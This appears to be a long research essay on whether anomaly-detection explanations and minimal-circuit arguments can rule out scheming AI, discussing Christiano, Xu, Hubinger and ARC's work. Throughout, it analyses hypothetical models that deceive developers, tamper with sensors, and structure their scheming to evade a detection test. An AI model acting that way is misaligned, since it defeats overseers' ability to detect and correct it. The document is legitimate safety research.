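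This works well for a question with two possible answers, but it does not cover another version of Varma's worry. Suppose the model also reasons strategically about *how* to answer, such as how confident to sound or which details will make it seem trustworthy. Those choices change from input to input, so replacing them with an average loses information. Say the model's beliefs account for 99% of the variation in its training outputs and its strategic reasoning accounts for the other 1%. If developers require a sub-explanation to account for 99.9% of the variation, the test cannot drop the strategic reasoning. Lowering the requirement to 98% would let the test drop it, but would also cause more false alarms.

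A model that understood the test could try to make its scheming hard to leave out by also using it for a small, honest part of the task on every input. Christiano could answer that the sub-explanation should freeze only the choice between truth and lies, and keep the reasoning about style. Whether that is possible depends on whether the network calculates the two separately.

### A model with a single goal

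The argument so far assumes that the model has a separate step for deciding whether to behave, which an explanation can replace with a constant. Matolcsi objects that a schemer betrays its developers for its "usual reason", which in effect denies that it needs such a step. Suppose that on every input the model searches for whichever output will bring it the most power in the long run. It never considers whether to behave. In training the search always returns the helpful output, but that output differs from one input to the next, so no constant can replace it. If someone froze the result of the search at its training average, the model would give the same answer to every question.

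| Step of the argument | Model with a separate check | Model with a single goal |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to behave | Yes, at an identifiable point | No, it only looks for the output that best serves its goal |
| The decision is the same throughout training | Yes, unless the model already misbehaves | There is no such decision, and the search gives varying results |
| Fixing the answer leaves training behaviour unchanged | Yes | No, fixing the result of the search ruins most outputs |
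| A smaller explanation leaves out the deliberation | Yes | No, the search produces all the good behaviour |
| That explanation fails when the model betrays | Yes | No, the same search accounts for the betrayal |

One could try to rescue the argument by defining the decision by the model's output, so that d(x) is 1 whenever the output matches what an honest model would say. Then d(x) = 1 throughout training, and "the model gives the honest answer" covers the training behaviour but not the betrayal. But this only restates the behaviour, and Christiano ruled out explanations of this kind in another reply under the Alignment Research Center's post. He wrote that a heuristic argument cannot just assert that a predictor works. It has to explain which activations (the numbers a network calculates on the way to its output) correlate with each other, and why that leads to the predictions.

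A model that makes predictions is perhaps unlikely to lack a separate decision. The paperclip-loving video predictor has to output accurate predictions to stay in use, so it presumably works out the accurate prediction and then outputs it. An explanation could follow the model's beliefs and treat the choice to report them as fixed. I expect the argument to be weaker for a model that takes actions. A schemer can arrive at the same action as a loyal assistant by working out what serves its own goal, so it need not compute what a loyal assistant would do as an intermediate result.

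Even where a decision exists, it may be spread across the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center, considers analysing a network one neuron at a time, on the grounds that a single neuron cannot be deceptive. Its author rejects this approach because deception, like all cognition, lies in how components interact. A useful decomposition therefore needs pieces that are simple and unable to coordinate. Xu similarly told Filan to expect "an entire layered mess of different mechanisms" rather than a list of distinct ones. An explanation might still be able to freeze a decision of this kind, but the best case for doing so is a decision captured by a single function d(x).

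### Xu's answer to the "same reasoning" objection

Filan raised a similar objection using examples of harmless behaviour. Xu did not want the test to flag an AI journalist for covering its first attempted coup, as long as it reported on the coup in its usual way. Filan then brought up an AI in charge of the army facing the coup, and a person learning chess. Both are reasoning as they always have, but only if their reasoning is described very generally. A description that general would also fit a model that is always waiting until it can take over.

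Xu accepted the objection and restated it using the example of a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI to do something new and drastic to deflect the meteor, but not to decide that humans are now distracted and start a rebellion. It is hard to see what notion of a mechanism would allow the first response and flag the second.

Xu's answer was to test only why a plan counts as good, not how the AI came up with it. In the vault, a plan counts as good if the diamond will appear on camera, so the test is whether it will appear for the normal reason, that it is in the vault. Filan imagined the devil turning up and demanding a game of chess for the diamond. Playing chess would be new, but if the AI won, the diamond would still appear on camera for the normal reason.

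Filan pointed out that developers would need either to find the part of the network that evaluates plans, which looks about as hard as finding mechanisms in the first place, or to build that part separately. Xu had neither approach in mind. An outside evaluator might work if it could predict consequences as well as the AI, but Xu could not say how to guarantee that and did not find this version of the hope particularly plausible.

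A more precise version uses two sensors. In Xu's example, a robber appears for the first time, and the AI can flip five levers at a cost of $1 each. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same to the other. The wall costs $3 and tampering costs $2, so a search for the cheapest plan that makes both sensors report a diamond will find tampering. A simple anomaly test doesn't help, because it flags both plans as new.

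Xu would instead consider sub-explanations that account for 99.9% of the training behaviour and for each sensor's individual reading in the new situation. The test is whether these sub-explanations must also account for both sensors reporting a diamond together.

- If the AI builds the wall, a sub-explanation has to include the wall to account for either reading. The wall keeps the diamond in place, and the link from a diamond to both sensors agreeing was essential in training, so the sub-explanation has to account for the agreement too.
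- If the AI tampers, each lever accounts for one reading. As with the camera and the scale in Xu's simpler example, a sub-explanation can leave out the rare coincidence of two faults. It then fails to account for the agreement, and the test flags the plan.

The test relies on an odd kind of reasoning, in which an explanation can include the claim that each sensor is on without including the claim that both are. Ordinary probability distributions do not allow this, which Xu gave as one reason ARC does not use them.

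Filan then objected that a single cause could also explain the tampering. If the AI is very good at getting what it wants, then "the AI wanted the sensors to report a diamond" explains why they agree, much as a real diamond would. Xu replied that this is too coarse to be a mechanism. Wanting a result does not imply that a particular action will achieve it, so the explanation has to describe what the action did to each sensor, which brings back the unusual coincidence. But Xu was also inclined to accept "the AI wanted X, therefore X" as a valid argument, and called the area confusing.

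The demand for detail is a reasonable answer to a plan that tampers with sensors one by one. It is a much weaker answer to Matolcsi's schemer because the test, by design, doesn't consider how the AI chooses its actions and relies on a predictor for their consequences. In the simplest case, Xu assumes that the predictor is benign, but described this assumption as unrealistic in many settings. If the predictor is itself a schemer, the "usual reason" objection applies to its predictions.

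Xu also had a cruder proposal for deceptive models. Developers would list every mechanism that was active in training, flag any mechanism not on the list, inspect it, and add it if it turned out to be harmless. This might be workable if the world changes slowly enough for people to take their time. It would catch the day-50 model, but a model with a single goal has used the same mechanism since training, so that mechanism would already be on the list. In 2023 Xu estimated a one in seven chance that the whole approach would work out roughly as planned within about five years.

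In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano has since described a use of explanations that does not require leaving anything out. His example is a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's methods would never output the word "trying", but an estimate of the program's chance of winning should fall in the games where it is not trying, because the explanation has to capture whatever makes trying lead to wins. In principle this could work for a model with a single goal. Christiano adds that an estimate of whether an investigation would find something horribly wrong would miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover. Handling tampering would therefore still require some way to refer to the causes of what people observe.

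### Small betrayals during training

The argument assumes that the model behaves well on every training input. Like the detection test, it still works if there are rare exceptions, but not if misbehaviour is so common that every adequate explanation must include it.

Xu would limit the rate by using a large, clean training set. If an AI never does anything terrible in a million independent samples, it is unlikely to do so much more often than once in a million on inputs of the same kind. (If the true rate were three in a million, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5%.) This works for murder, which people would notice in a training set, but not for the small, invisible acts of subversion that worry Matolcsi, because a data set full of them would look clean. Subversion can also be a matter of degree. If a model always shades its advice slightly in its own favour, there is no constant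 "behave well" for an explanation to use.

Filan's interview includes one idea for checking that a training set is clean. A network with random weights is too incoherent to hack the sensors, so if the camera shows a diamond after it acts, the diamond is there. Developers could then check whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason when a more sophisticated version of the network acts. Xu did not quite know how this would work. If developers compared each version only with the previous one, many small changes might each pass the check but add up to a final version that works quite differently from the first.

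### Concepts that do not match ours

The final step of the argument requires the explanation to fail when something goes wrong. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar described how it might not. A network's prediction that the diamond will stay on camera can be explained in two ways. One, in human terms, is that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the network predicts such things correctly. The other is an account of how the network's circuits produce the prediction, and it might still hold on an input where the human explanation is false. The network's apparent grasp of object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist from one moment to the next, might be a group of circuits that only resembled a real grasp of it on the training data. Varma suggested a network with an alien notion of object permanence, which a very capable robber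 could exploit.

Christiano replied that an explanation covering both the training data and the theft is not a problem as long as another covers only the training data. He was willing to assume that the network's concepts are as strange as possible. But he wanted a concrete story about what happens in the world to make the diamond look undisturbed, and about a circuit that naturally handles both this and the normal case. He could not find an example and tentatively believed there are none.

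A very shallow predictor comes close to being a counterexample to Christiano's claim. Suppose a network relies on the rule that the vault looks the same from one frame to the next unless an alarm goes off. If a robber disables the alarm and swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the rule still gives the right prediction, for the same reason as in training. This does not refute the claim, which is about what the model knows, because this network does not know that anything odd is happening. But the owner has still lost the diamond, and a search for plans that keep a diamond visible on camera could find this one.

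ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes this possibility seriously and illustrates it with prime numbers. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by choosing a random smaller number a, raising it to the power n, and dividing the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, 3⁷ = 2187 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so 7 passes. But 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 9, so 9 fails.

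Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a without being prime. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n with no repeated prime factors always passes if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. For 561, this holds because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. A prime n meets the condition trivially, because its only prime factor is n itself. The same condition covers both the primes and the Carmichael numbers, which might otherwise look like a series of coincidences.

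Suppose someone has seen only primes pass the test, and asks an AI for a large number that passes and also has some other property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the AI may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good-looking results might return one that tampers with the sensors, even though its predictor could not distinguish it from a plan that really works.

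Better tests exist that correctly reject Carmichael numbers, so primes are not a real counterexample. When the post appeared, Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason is that such a claim would apply to every possible calculation, and failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for anything so general. Another is that a better test may exist but be hard to find. People knew the Fermat test for many years before they discovered a stronger one in the 1970s, and ARC has no obvious automatic way to get from the first to the second.

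## Whether the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive

The idea that one can skip a deceptive model's strategic reasoning predates the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano applied it to circuits in *Open question* (2018), a short and very informal post in which he asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem can be a daemon. A daemon is a goal-pursuing process that arises inside a learned algorithm and performs the task only as a means to its own ends. Christiano's question is easier to state exactly than the conjecture about explanations, because a circuit has a definite size.

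A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. It has no loops, so each gate works once per input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and a minimal circuit for a task is the smallest one that performs the task to a given standard. Christiano's example of a task is predicting his own behaviour with a certain accuracy.

Christiano was already fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. The method puts no limit on how long a program may run, so a short program can reason at length about whether to cooperate. Christiano blamed "too much compute". A minimal circuit is more constrained because every step of reasoning takes gates, and he suspected that minimal circuits contain no daemons. He did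 not think the answer mattered much in itself, because practical learning methods strongly favour short descriptions, for instance by using the same weights in many places. But he thought the question resembled more important ones and that people had unusually good intuitions about it.

### Why a small circuit seems to have no room for a daemon

Christiano gave two reasons to expect that the smallest circuit for a task cannot be deceptive. One applies the argument about replacing a constant decision to circuit size. A daemon has to work out each time that it should predict well, so a circuit with that conclusion built in is smaller.

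The other reason is that the daemon solves the problem, so some of its gates must do the work of solving it. Those gates form a smaller circuit inside the daemon. Nobody has to know how to extract that circuit, because the minimal circuit is the smallest one that does the task and is therefore no larger than any that could be extracted from a daemon.

The comparison is simple for a daemon with separate parts. Suppose it has a solver with S gates, a check with C gates that tests whether betrayal would be advantageous, a harmful branch with H gates, and a selector with M gates that outputs the result of either the solver or the harmful branch.

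size of the daemon = S + C + H + M

size of the solver alone = S

Suppose a daemon consists of a solver with 1,000,000 gates, a check with 5,000, a harmful branch with 200,000 and a selector with 100, for a total of 1,205,100 gates. In training the check never leads to betrayal, so the solver alone gives the same outputs with 205,100 fewer gates. The daemon is therefore not the smallest circuit for the task, and this would be true even if the extra parts added only one gate.

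A slightly more general version does not need separate parts. If a gate gives the same output on every training input, replacing it with that constant removes at least one gate without changing the circuit's behaviour in training. So, as long as constants don't count towards circuit size, a minimal circuit contains no gate that is constant throughout training. According to *training trace priors and speed priors*, the simplest form of a decision to defect is a gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment. That post discusses a rule for choosing circuits that penalises such gates directly, but choosing the smallest circuit would remove them even without that penalty.

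The computation a model saves by not being deceptive may be too small to matter outside the ideal case. A deceptive model has to know what its developers want in order to imitate a well-behaved one, and working this out afresh each time would take a lot of computation. But *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, points out that a model with memory could store the answer and would then need only the extra computation to look it up. Selecting the model that uses the least computation possible would still exclude such a model, but a training process that only roughly favours less computation might not.

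### Upstream and downstream daemons

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai gave the example of evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but instead of having that goal, humans want things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as tasty food and friends. Wei Dai thought a minimal circuit might well have goals of this kind too, because working out from first principles that eating helps one to reproduce takes a lot of computation, which a circuit that simply pursues food avoids. Such a circuit would keep pursuing food in an environment where eating no longer helped it reproduce.

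Christiano agreed, and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to the desired result in training, as eating leads to having descendants. A downstream daemon produces the desired result because that result leads to something else it wants. For example, a predictor that wants paperclips might predict accurately so that it stays in use. Christiano's reasons for expecting minimal circuits to be safe apply only to downstream daemons, where removing the reasoning that leads from paperclips to accurate predictions saves gates. Replacing an upstream daemon's proxy goal with the desired result would add gates, because the proxy is a shortcut.

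The smallest circuit for a task can rely on a proxy. Suppose the task is to report whether a diamond is in a vault. One input bit records whether the diamond is there, another records whether a camera shows a diamond, and the two always match in training. A wire from either bit to the output gives the right answer on every training input and uses no gates, so choosing the smallest circuit does not rule out the wire from the camera bit. That wire is not a daemon, since it pursues no goal, but it gives the wrong answer on any new input where the two bits differ.

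Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but also much easier to deal with. Developers can test a system in a wider range of cases, which will expose one that merely has the wrong proxy, and then retrain it. In his view, people who are pessimistic about this remedy usually imagine a daemon that starts upstream and becomes downstream as it grows more capable, at which point it may recognise the tests.

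### Hubinger's combined task

The best-known argument that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive is Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). It concerns circuits that learn while they run. Suppose each input contains a set of labelled pictures and one unlabelled picture, which the circuit must label. The categories change from input to input, so the circuit cannot rely on a fixed set. It may have to do some machine learning of its own, searching for a good policy (a rule for choosing outputs or actions) and then running it.

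Hubinger describes each task T by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where an episode starts, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward for each action. V_T(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect on T. A policy counts as deceptive if there is any state in which it behaves deceptively. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Take n tasks, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average reward over them is at least some number B. Assume that π_learn works by searching for a good policy for the task in front of it and then running that policy.
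2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, T_bad, the policy that π_learn finds and runs is deceptive.
3. Combine all n tasks into a single task T\*. Each episode of T\* starts in one of the original tasks, chosen with probability 1/n. It then follows that task's own rules and never crosses into another.
4. The expected reward of any policy on T\* is now its average over the original tasks, V_T\*(π) = (1/n) × (the sum of V_T(π) over the n tasks).
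5. A circuit therefore reaches B on T\* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the original tasks. The two requirements are the same, so the same circuit, π_learn, is the smallest that meets them.
6. T_bad is part of T\*, so π_learn behaves deceptively in some state of T\*. The minimal circuit for the single task T\* is deceptive.

For example, a circuit that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks has an average score of 0.8, and its expected score on the combined task is also 0.8. If B is 0.8, the circuit passes in both cases.

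Under the definition, a circuit can be deceptive even if the state in which it behaves deceptively never comes up in training. A state that never comes up has no effect on the average reward. This is the case people worry about with schemers.

The proof is correct, but the strength of the argument depends on the two assumptions in steps 1 and 2. The proof shows only that two open problems are equivalent. If the minimal circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive on one of them, then the minimal circuit for a single task can be deceptive, and the converse is trivial. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property, and that it doesn't use the assumption about search either. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be much more general, and replied that the story about search is there to make the assumptions believable.

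#### Would the smallest circuit learn?

A circuit could store the right policy instead of learning it. A critic in the comments asked why the smallest circuit would not do this, since the argument for removing deception from a minimal circuit should also apply to search, leaving only the search's result. People use machine learning because they cannot write down a good image classifier directly, but the best classifier might still be smaller than the process that finds it.

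Hubinger expected a lookup table to be smaller than a learning circuit only until there are enough problems. If a stored solution takes 10,000 gates per problem and a general learning circuit takes a billion gates regardless of the number of problems, the learning circuit is smaller once there are more than 100,000 problems. Hubinger's other example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it would be surprising if any circuit were smaller than one that repeatedly steps downhill. The critic conceded that no table could cover an infinite set of inputs, but still expected a collection of very good direct rules to take fewer gates than learning.

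Hubinger's argument seems stronger than the critic's for tasks like the one with the labelled pictures. The right policy there depends on data supplied with the input, so there is no single policy to build in. The critic's point is stronger for tasks that look varied but share the same few solutions.

#### Would the search find something deceptive?

The second assumption is harder to assess. Hubinger argues that the smallest search circuit does not find the smallest policy, because the requirement to be small applies only to the circuit that searches. The policy it finds can therefore be deceptive even if deception uses extra gates.

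A deceptive policy found by an inner search need not make the circuit larger, because the policy is data to the circuit, like the labelled pictures. The gates that run it are general-purpose and are needed whatever the policy is. If the policy checks whether betrayal would be advantageous, no gate exists only for that check, so none can be removed. The circuit also needs enough gates to run the longest policy that any of its problems requires, so on an easier problem it can run a deceptive policy that is longer than necessary.

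Hubinger also gives a reason to expect the search to favour deceptive policies. He thinks a search for short programs that do well is likely to find powerful optimisers with simple goals. Most simple goals are not what developers want, but many optimisers with such goals would gain from doing well enough for the search to choose them. This is Christiano's worry about Solomonoff induction, applied to a circuit. Hubinger warned that the argument about short programs does not transfer directly to real machine learning. Not everyone accepts the argument as a whole. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), for example, does not "fully buy the proof".

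Hubinger called the gap between the outer and inner search the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". The goal is to find a standard for which the best circuit, when it searches for policies, applies the same standard to them. A researcher whom Hubinger mentored tried several candidates in 2022. One was to allow only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate's output goes to just one place. Parts of the tree that solve different tasks then cannot share gates, so if the whole circuit is minimal, each part must be too. But such a circuit has to redo a calculation every time it needs the result again, and the researcher expected these circuits to be uncompetitive and to generalise badly. Nearly all of the other ideas failed as well.

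Hubinger concluded that penalising computation cannot solve deception on its own, but left open that it might be part of a solution. That seems right. The result holds only under certain conditions, but these are common because large models are good at learning from examples in their input.

### Agents that the task brings in

Commenters on Christiano's post offered two counterexamples that involve no inner learning. In both, the circuit has to predict an agent, and the agent causes problems.

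The first comes from a commenter who took up Christiano's example of predicting Christiano. Suppose the task is to predict what he will say about a question after thinking for n steps, where n ranges from 1 to k. The straightforward circuit chains k copies of a simulator, each of which advances his thinking by one step. A selector then picks the answer from the nth copy. If each copy takes s gates and the selector takes m, the circuit has ks + m gates in total.

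Leaving out the selector and always using the last copy's answer reduces the circuit's size to ks. Normally that would give wrong answers, because the simulated person would have thought for too long. But suppose the real Christiano has resolved that, on any question that might be used in training, he will settle on an answer by step n and keep it. The smaller circuit is then accurate throughout training. If k is 10 and n is 3, the simulated person has seven spare steps. On a question that he can tell is not from training, he can use all seven to pursue his own aims.

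Another commenter objected that if the extra steps never change the answer, a single copy of the simulator would be enough, and the circuit would be smaller. That would be true if the first step always gave the final answer. But if some training questions have n = 10 and need all ten steps of thought, every copy is needed for some inputs and idle only on others.

One could also try to remove the part of the simulated person that recognises training questions. The original commenter doubted that this would be possible if the person is something like a neural network, because the parts that recognise training questions would also help produce ordinary answers. The commenter argued more generally that if a task only sometimes requires simulating an agent, the agent has a chance to misbehave whenever it is not needed, provided that it can choose to pass its input through unchanged.

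The example is clever but incomplete. It shows that the exploitable circuit is smaller than one safe circuit, but not every safe circuit. A more compact circuit might predict the same answers without going through the person's thinking step by step. The example also depends on a real person who plans to exploit whoever builds the predictor.

In the other counterexample, developers train a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, and they use its predictions to play well. The circuit then contains a model of someone trying to beat them. The developers asked for a model of an adversary, so its presence alone would not be a fair objection. The commenter therefore added that the later games differ from the training games, and that the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent pretends to be a different player, one who looks for a strategy whose best reply is as exploitable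 as possible.

Suppose the opponent always leaves the left flank open. The best reply is to attack there with everything, which leaves the attacker's own base undefended. The developers win every training game this way, but once the games count, the opponent attacks the base. The minimal circuit had to include the player who set the trap in order to predict the training moves, and the commenter considers this player the daemon.

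The circuit is probably not deceptive here. It has to reproduce the moves in the training games, but it can do that without representing the opponent's plan to change tactics later, because the plan has no effect in training. A minimal circuit would leave the plan out and keep predicting an open left flank. The developers would lose because their predictor was wrong, and it would be the real opponent who had deceived them. The loss would be just as bad, but the case is closer to misleading training data than to a scheming model.

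The question is difficult partly because nobody has defined what it means for a circuit to contain a daemon. One commenter described a minimal circuit that simulates any program it receives. Given a program that imitates a human, it will run a goal-pursuing agent, though nothing is wrong with the circuit. Another suggested defining a daemon as more optimisation than the task needs. But suppose the task is to imitate an agent whose choices are replaced by random ones 5% of the time. The smallest adequate circuit would not memorise the random choices, so it would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the thing it imitates.

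Christiano did not expect to have a clean definition before a theorem about it. He thought any theorem would have to assume that the problem is "generic", to exclude problems with agents built into them. This assumption would exclude both prediction examples but not obviously Hubinger's, since a task can require learning without containing an agent.

### Christiano's verdict

In a 2021 comment, Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question of whether minimal circuits are free of daemons. He then asked whether the search for minimal circuits can itself cause deception, or whether the deception always has another cause.

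Penalising computation might still help if the search is innocent. Christiano imagined a scenario that matches Hubinger's counterexample. Developers have a way to search for models that is competitive with other methods and never produces deception, perhaps because it heavily penalises computation. They use it to find a model M. To make a forecast, M runs its own search without the same precautions and finds a second model, X, which does well on a small training set but is treacherous.

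But M could instead use the safe method for its inner search, find a different model X\*, and report the forecast of X\*. Suppose M's evaluators cannot check its forecasts directly, for example because the forecasts concern the distant future, but do understand why the safe method is safer. Where X and X\* disagree, the evaluators will trust X\* more and give M a better score for using it. Training would then push M to take the same precautions in its inner search that the developers took when training M. Christiano called it totally unclear whether this could work at every level, but he did not want the counterexample to scare people away from the whole approach.

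None of the counterexamples shows a preference for few gates creating a scheme where there was none. In Hubinger's, the deception comes from an inner search that does not use that preference. In the prediction examples, an agent with hostile aims is part of what the circuit has to predict. The preference is partly responsible in the case of the simulated thinker, however, because the circuit lost its selector to save gates, and the selector had made the spare steps harmless.

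### Why nobody has a recipe for shrinking a daemon

A natural way to prove that minimal circuits are safe would be to find a procedure that turns any daemon that solves a problem into a smaller circuit that solves it equally well. Then no daemon could be minimal. For the daemon with a separate solver, check and harmful branch, the procedure is to keep only the solver.

Christiano pointed out that no efficient procedure can do this in general, because a daemon may be cryptographically obfuscated. Its gates may be so scrambled that nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of them do what.

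Suppose, for example, that a daemon's decision is a single bit d, which is always 1 in training. The circuit can spread d over three wires instead of storing it on one. Two of the wires carry bits a and b, which vary from input to input like coin flips. The third carries 1 if an odd number of a, b and d are 1, and 0 otherwise. None of the wires is constant and no two of them are related, so the rule about constant gates doesn't remove any of them. Someone would have to look at all three together to see that d never changes. Later gates can compute with the three pieces without ever recombining them into d. Three wires are easy to check, but serious obfuscation scrambles an entire computation in ways that nobody can efficiently undo.

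A commenter replied that the procedure need not be efficient, since the theorem only requires a smaller circuit to exist. That is correct, and Christiano claimed only that obfuscation rules out most of the obvious strategies for a proof. But people usually prove that a smaller version of something exists by describing how to build it, and such a description tends to yield an efficient method.

Another commenter asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a plain counterpart that is at least as small. This is plausible, because obfuscation normally starts with an ordinary circuit and adds machinery to it. If it is true, an obfuscated daemon is never minimal, and obfuscation makes it harder to prove that minimal circuits are safe but is not a reason to think they are dangerous.

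### From circuits to explanations

A minimal circuit has to compute the right output for each input, whereas an explanation only has to account for a statistic of the outputs, such as their average or how much they vary. In the Alignment Research Center's formulation of anomaly detection, an explanation has to account for the difference f(x\*) − E[f] on a new input x\*, where f(x\*) is some property of the model's output and E[f] is its average in training. An explanation is also about one given model, while the search for a minimal circuit can return any circuit that performs the task.

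An example from the Alignment Research Center illustrates the second difference. A circuit with eight inputs outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. The smallest circuit for the same task ignores seven of the inputs and outputs "x₁ or not x₁", which is always true. This smaller circuit does not explain why the original always outputs TRUE. The original does so because its bottom half mirrors its top half, with every AND exchanged for an OR and the NOT gates arranged to match, so the two halves always give opposite answers. One of those answers is always TRUE, so the final OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE.

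Put side by side, with D the training distribution, M the model and G the procedure that turns arguments into estimates, the two problems are:

- **Minimal circuit:** find the smallest circuit c that performs well on D.
- **Explanation:** find the smallest set of arguments Π for which G(average loss of M on D | Π) is low.

M appears only in the second. Neither ARC nor its critics appear to have worked out which arguments about circuits still hold after this change, so the assessments below are inferences from the definitions and not anyone's published position.

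An explanation is tied to one model, which removes much of the reason for optimism. The smallest circuit for a task is chosen from all possible circuits, and some direct solver may well be smaller than a schemer with a single goal and no separate decision to behave well. But if the model to be explained is such a schemer, a direct solver that exists only outside it doesn't help. The intuition that a daemon contains a smaller circuit that does the useful work applies to explanations only if that work is a distinct part of the model. So even a proof that minimal circuits are never deceptive would not establish the conjecture about explanations.

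Christiano ran into a related problem in 2021, when he tried to turn his intuition about circuits into a method for getting honest answers from a powerful predictor. He planned to train a small, fast circuit to read the predictor's internals and answer questions about them. The biggest problem he saw was that the predictor might already contain bad answers, perhaps because someone in the world it models is writing them down. The small circuit could then copy them with almost no computation. Penalising the circuit for the predictor's computation as well would prevent this, but would encourage it to redo everything from scratch. He then considered penalising it for the computation needed to *justify* the answers. Copying from a simulated person would then be penalised as much as simulating the person, so copying would lose its advantage. This rule is a step from circuits towards explanations,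 because it measures the computation needed to justify an answer rather than to produce it. He still thought that probably nothing like this would work, though he was becoming more optimistic.

Moving from circuits to explanations also helps in two ways. The detection reading of the conjecture requires only that *some* small explanation leaves out the harm, whereas Christiano's question was about the smallest circuit. An explanation can also state a fact that a circuit would need gates to enforce.

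This is enough to answer the example of the simulated thinker, at least in principle. The safe circuit in that example was not the smallest because it needed a selector to ignore the spare steps, but an explanation needs no selector. It can state that, in training, the answer stays the same from step n onwards, without giving the person's reasons for keeping it the same. If the person uses the spare steps to change the answer to a question, that statement is false and the explanation fails, as it should. The one doubt is whether "the answer stays the same" is a legitimate part of an explanation or only restates the behaviour.

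The game against a patient opponent also fails as an example of a deceptive smallest circuit. If the circuit leaves out the opponent's plan to switch tactics, its later predictions are simply errors, which the detection reading does not count as deception. If the circuit includes the plan, it will predict the switch correctly and the developers will not be misled.

The smallest circuit can still rely on a proxy. The wire from the camera bit to the output has only one explanation, that it copies the camera, and this holds equally well when the camera is wrong. The owner can therefore still lose the diamond, but as with the shallow predictor that relies on an alarm, this does not refute the detection reading.

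Hubinger's counterexample survives in part, and it is the most troubling of those that do. A short explanation of a model that learns as it runs would describe the learning procedure and why the policies it finds tend to do well. It would not describe each policy, for the same reason that a minimal circuit would not store each one. An explanation that stops there may cover a treacherous policy as well as an honest one, since the same procedure found both and both did well on the examples. To catch the treachery, researchers would also have to explain why the specific policy does well. The argument about replacing a constant decision could then apply to that policy. But the model may find a new policy for every input, so researchers would have to explain each one afresh, rather than just compare it with an explanation they had prepared in advance.

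Obfuscation is a much more serious threat when somebody has to explain a given model than when they can choose the smallest circuit for a task. An obfuscated daemon is unlikely to be the smallest circuit for any task, so somebody looking for minimal circuits would never choose it. But a model that somebody has to explain may already be obfuscated. In that case, a short explanation that separates its good behaviour from its harmful behaviour may exist, but there may be no efficient way to find it.

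## How the answer changes with the measure of simplicity

Simplicity can be measured by gate count, but also by a program's length or running time, and a deceptive program may be simple by one measure and complex by another. The choice of measure affects the conjecture in two ways. The kind of simplicity that training favours influences whether developers end up with a deceptive model at all. Researchers also need a measure to decide which explanation of that model is the simplest.

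### Length, gates and time

The description length of an output, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff induction gives a program p of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|), so every extra bit halves the weight. Running time is the number of steps the program takes. An instruction to repeat something a billion times is hardly longer than one to repeat it twice, but carrying it out takes far more steps. Gate count behaves more like running time, because a circuit needs new gates for each repetition. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* also lists circuit depth, the length of the longest chain of gates that have to work one after another.

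Description length depends on the programming language. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, notes that people often ignore this because any language can imitate any other with a fixed number of extra bits. But if two programs differ by 300 bits and the imitation takes 1,000 bits, the choice of language could decide which program is shorter. Carlsmith therefore often measures simplicity by counting the parameters (weights) that a network uses to encode an algorithm.

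Christiano expects daemons when simplicity is measured by description length, because that measure ignores how much computation a program does. Carlsmith describes an extreme case that others have proposed, in which a very short program simulates a simple physics for so long that intelligent beings evolve. The beings work out that somebody is using the program's output, and they supply correct predictions as part of a plan to escape. If programs were selected only for speed, one that made the predictions directly would easily beat this one. But real learning methods strongly favour short descriptions, as Christiano pointed out in *Open question*, so even a proof that the fastest program is never deceptive would not show what training produces.

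### Putting a price on running time

Take two invented programs that give the same outputs throughout training. Program A contains a full statement of the goal its developers intended and pursues it directly. Program B has a short goal of its own, and on every run it works out that it should do what the developers want for now. A is 1,200 bits long and takes 1.0 million steps. B is 900 bits long and takes 1.5 million steps. A mixed measure sets a price λ on each step:

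cost = bits + λ × steps

| λ | Cost of A | Cost of B | Simpler program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 900 | B |
| 0.0003 | 1,500 | 1,350 | B |
| 0.0006 | 1,800 | 1,800 | Tie |
| 0.001 | 2,200 | 2,400 | A |

B saves 300 bits and spends 500,000 extra steps, so the order flips at λ = 300 / 500,000 = 0.0006.

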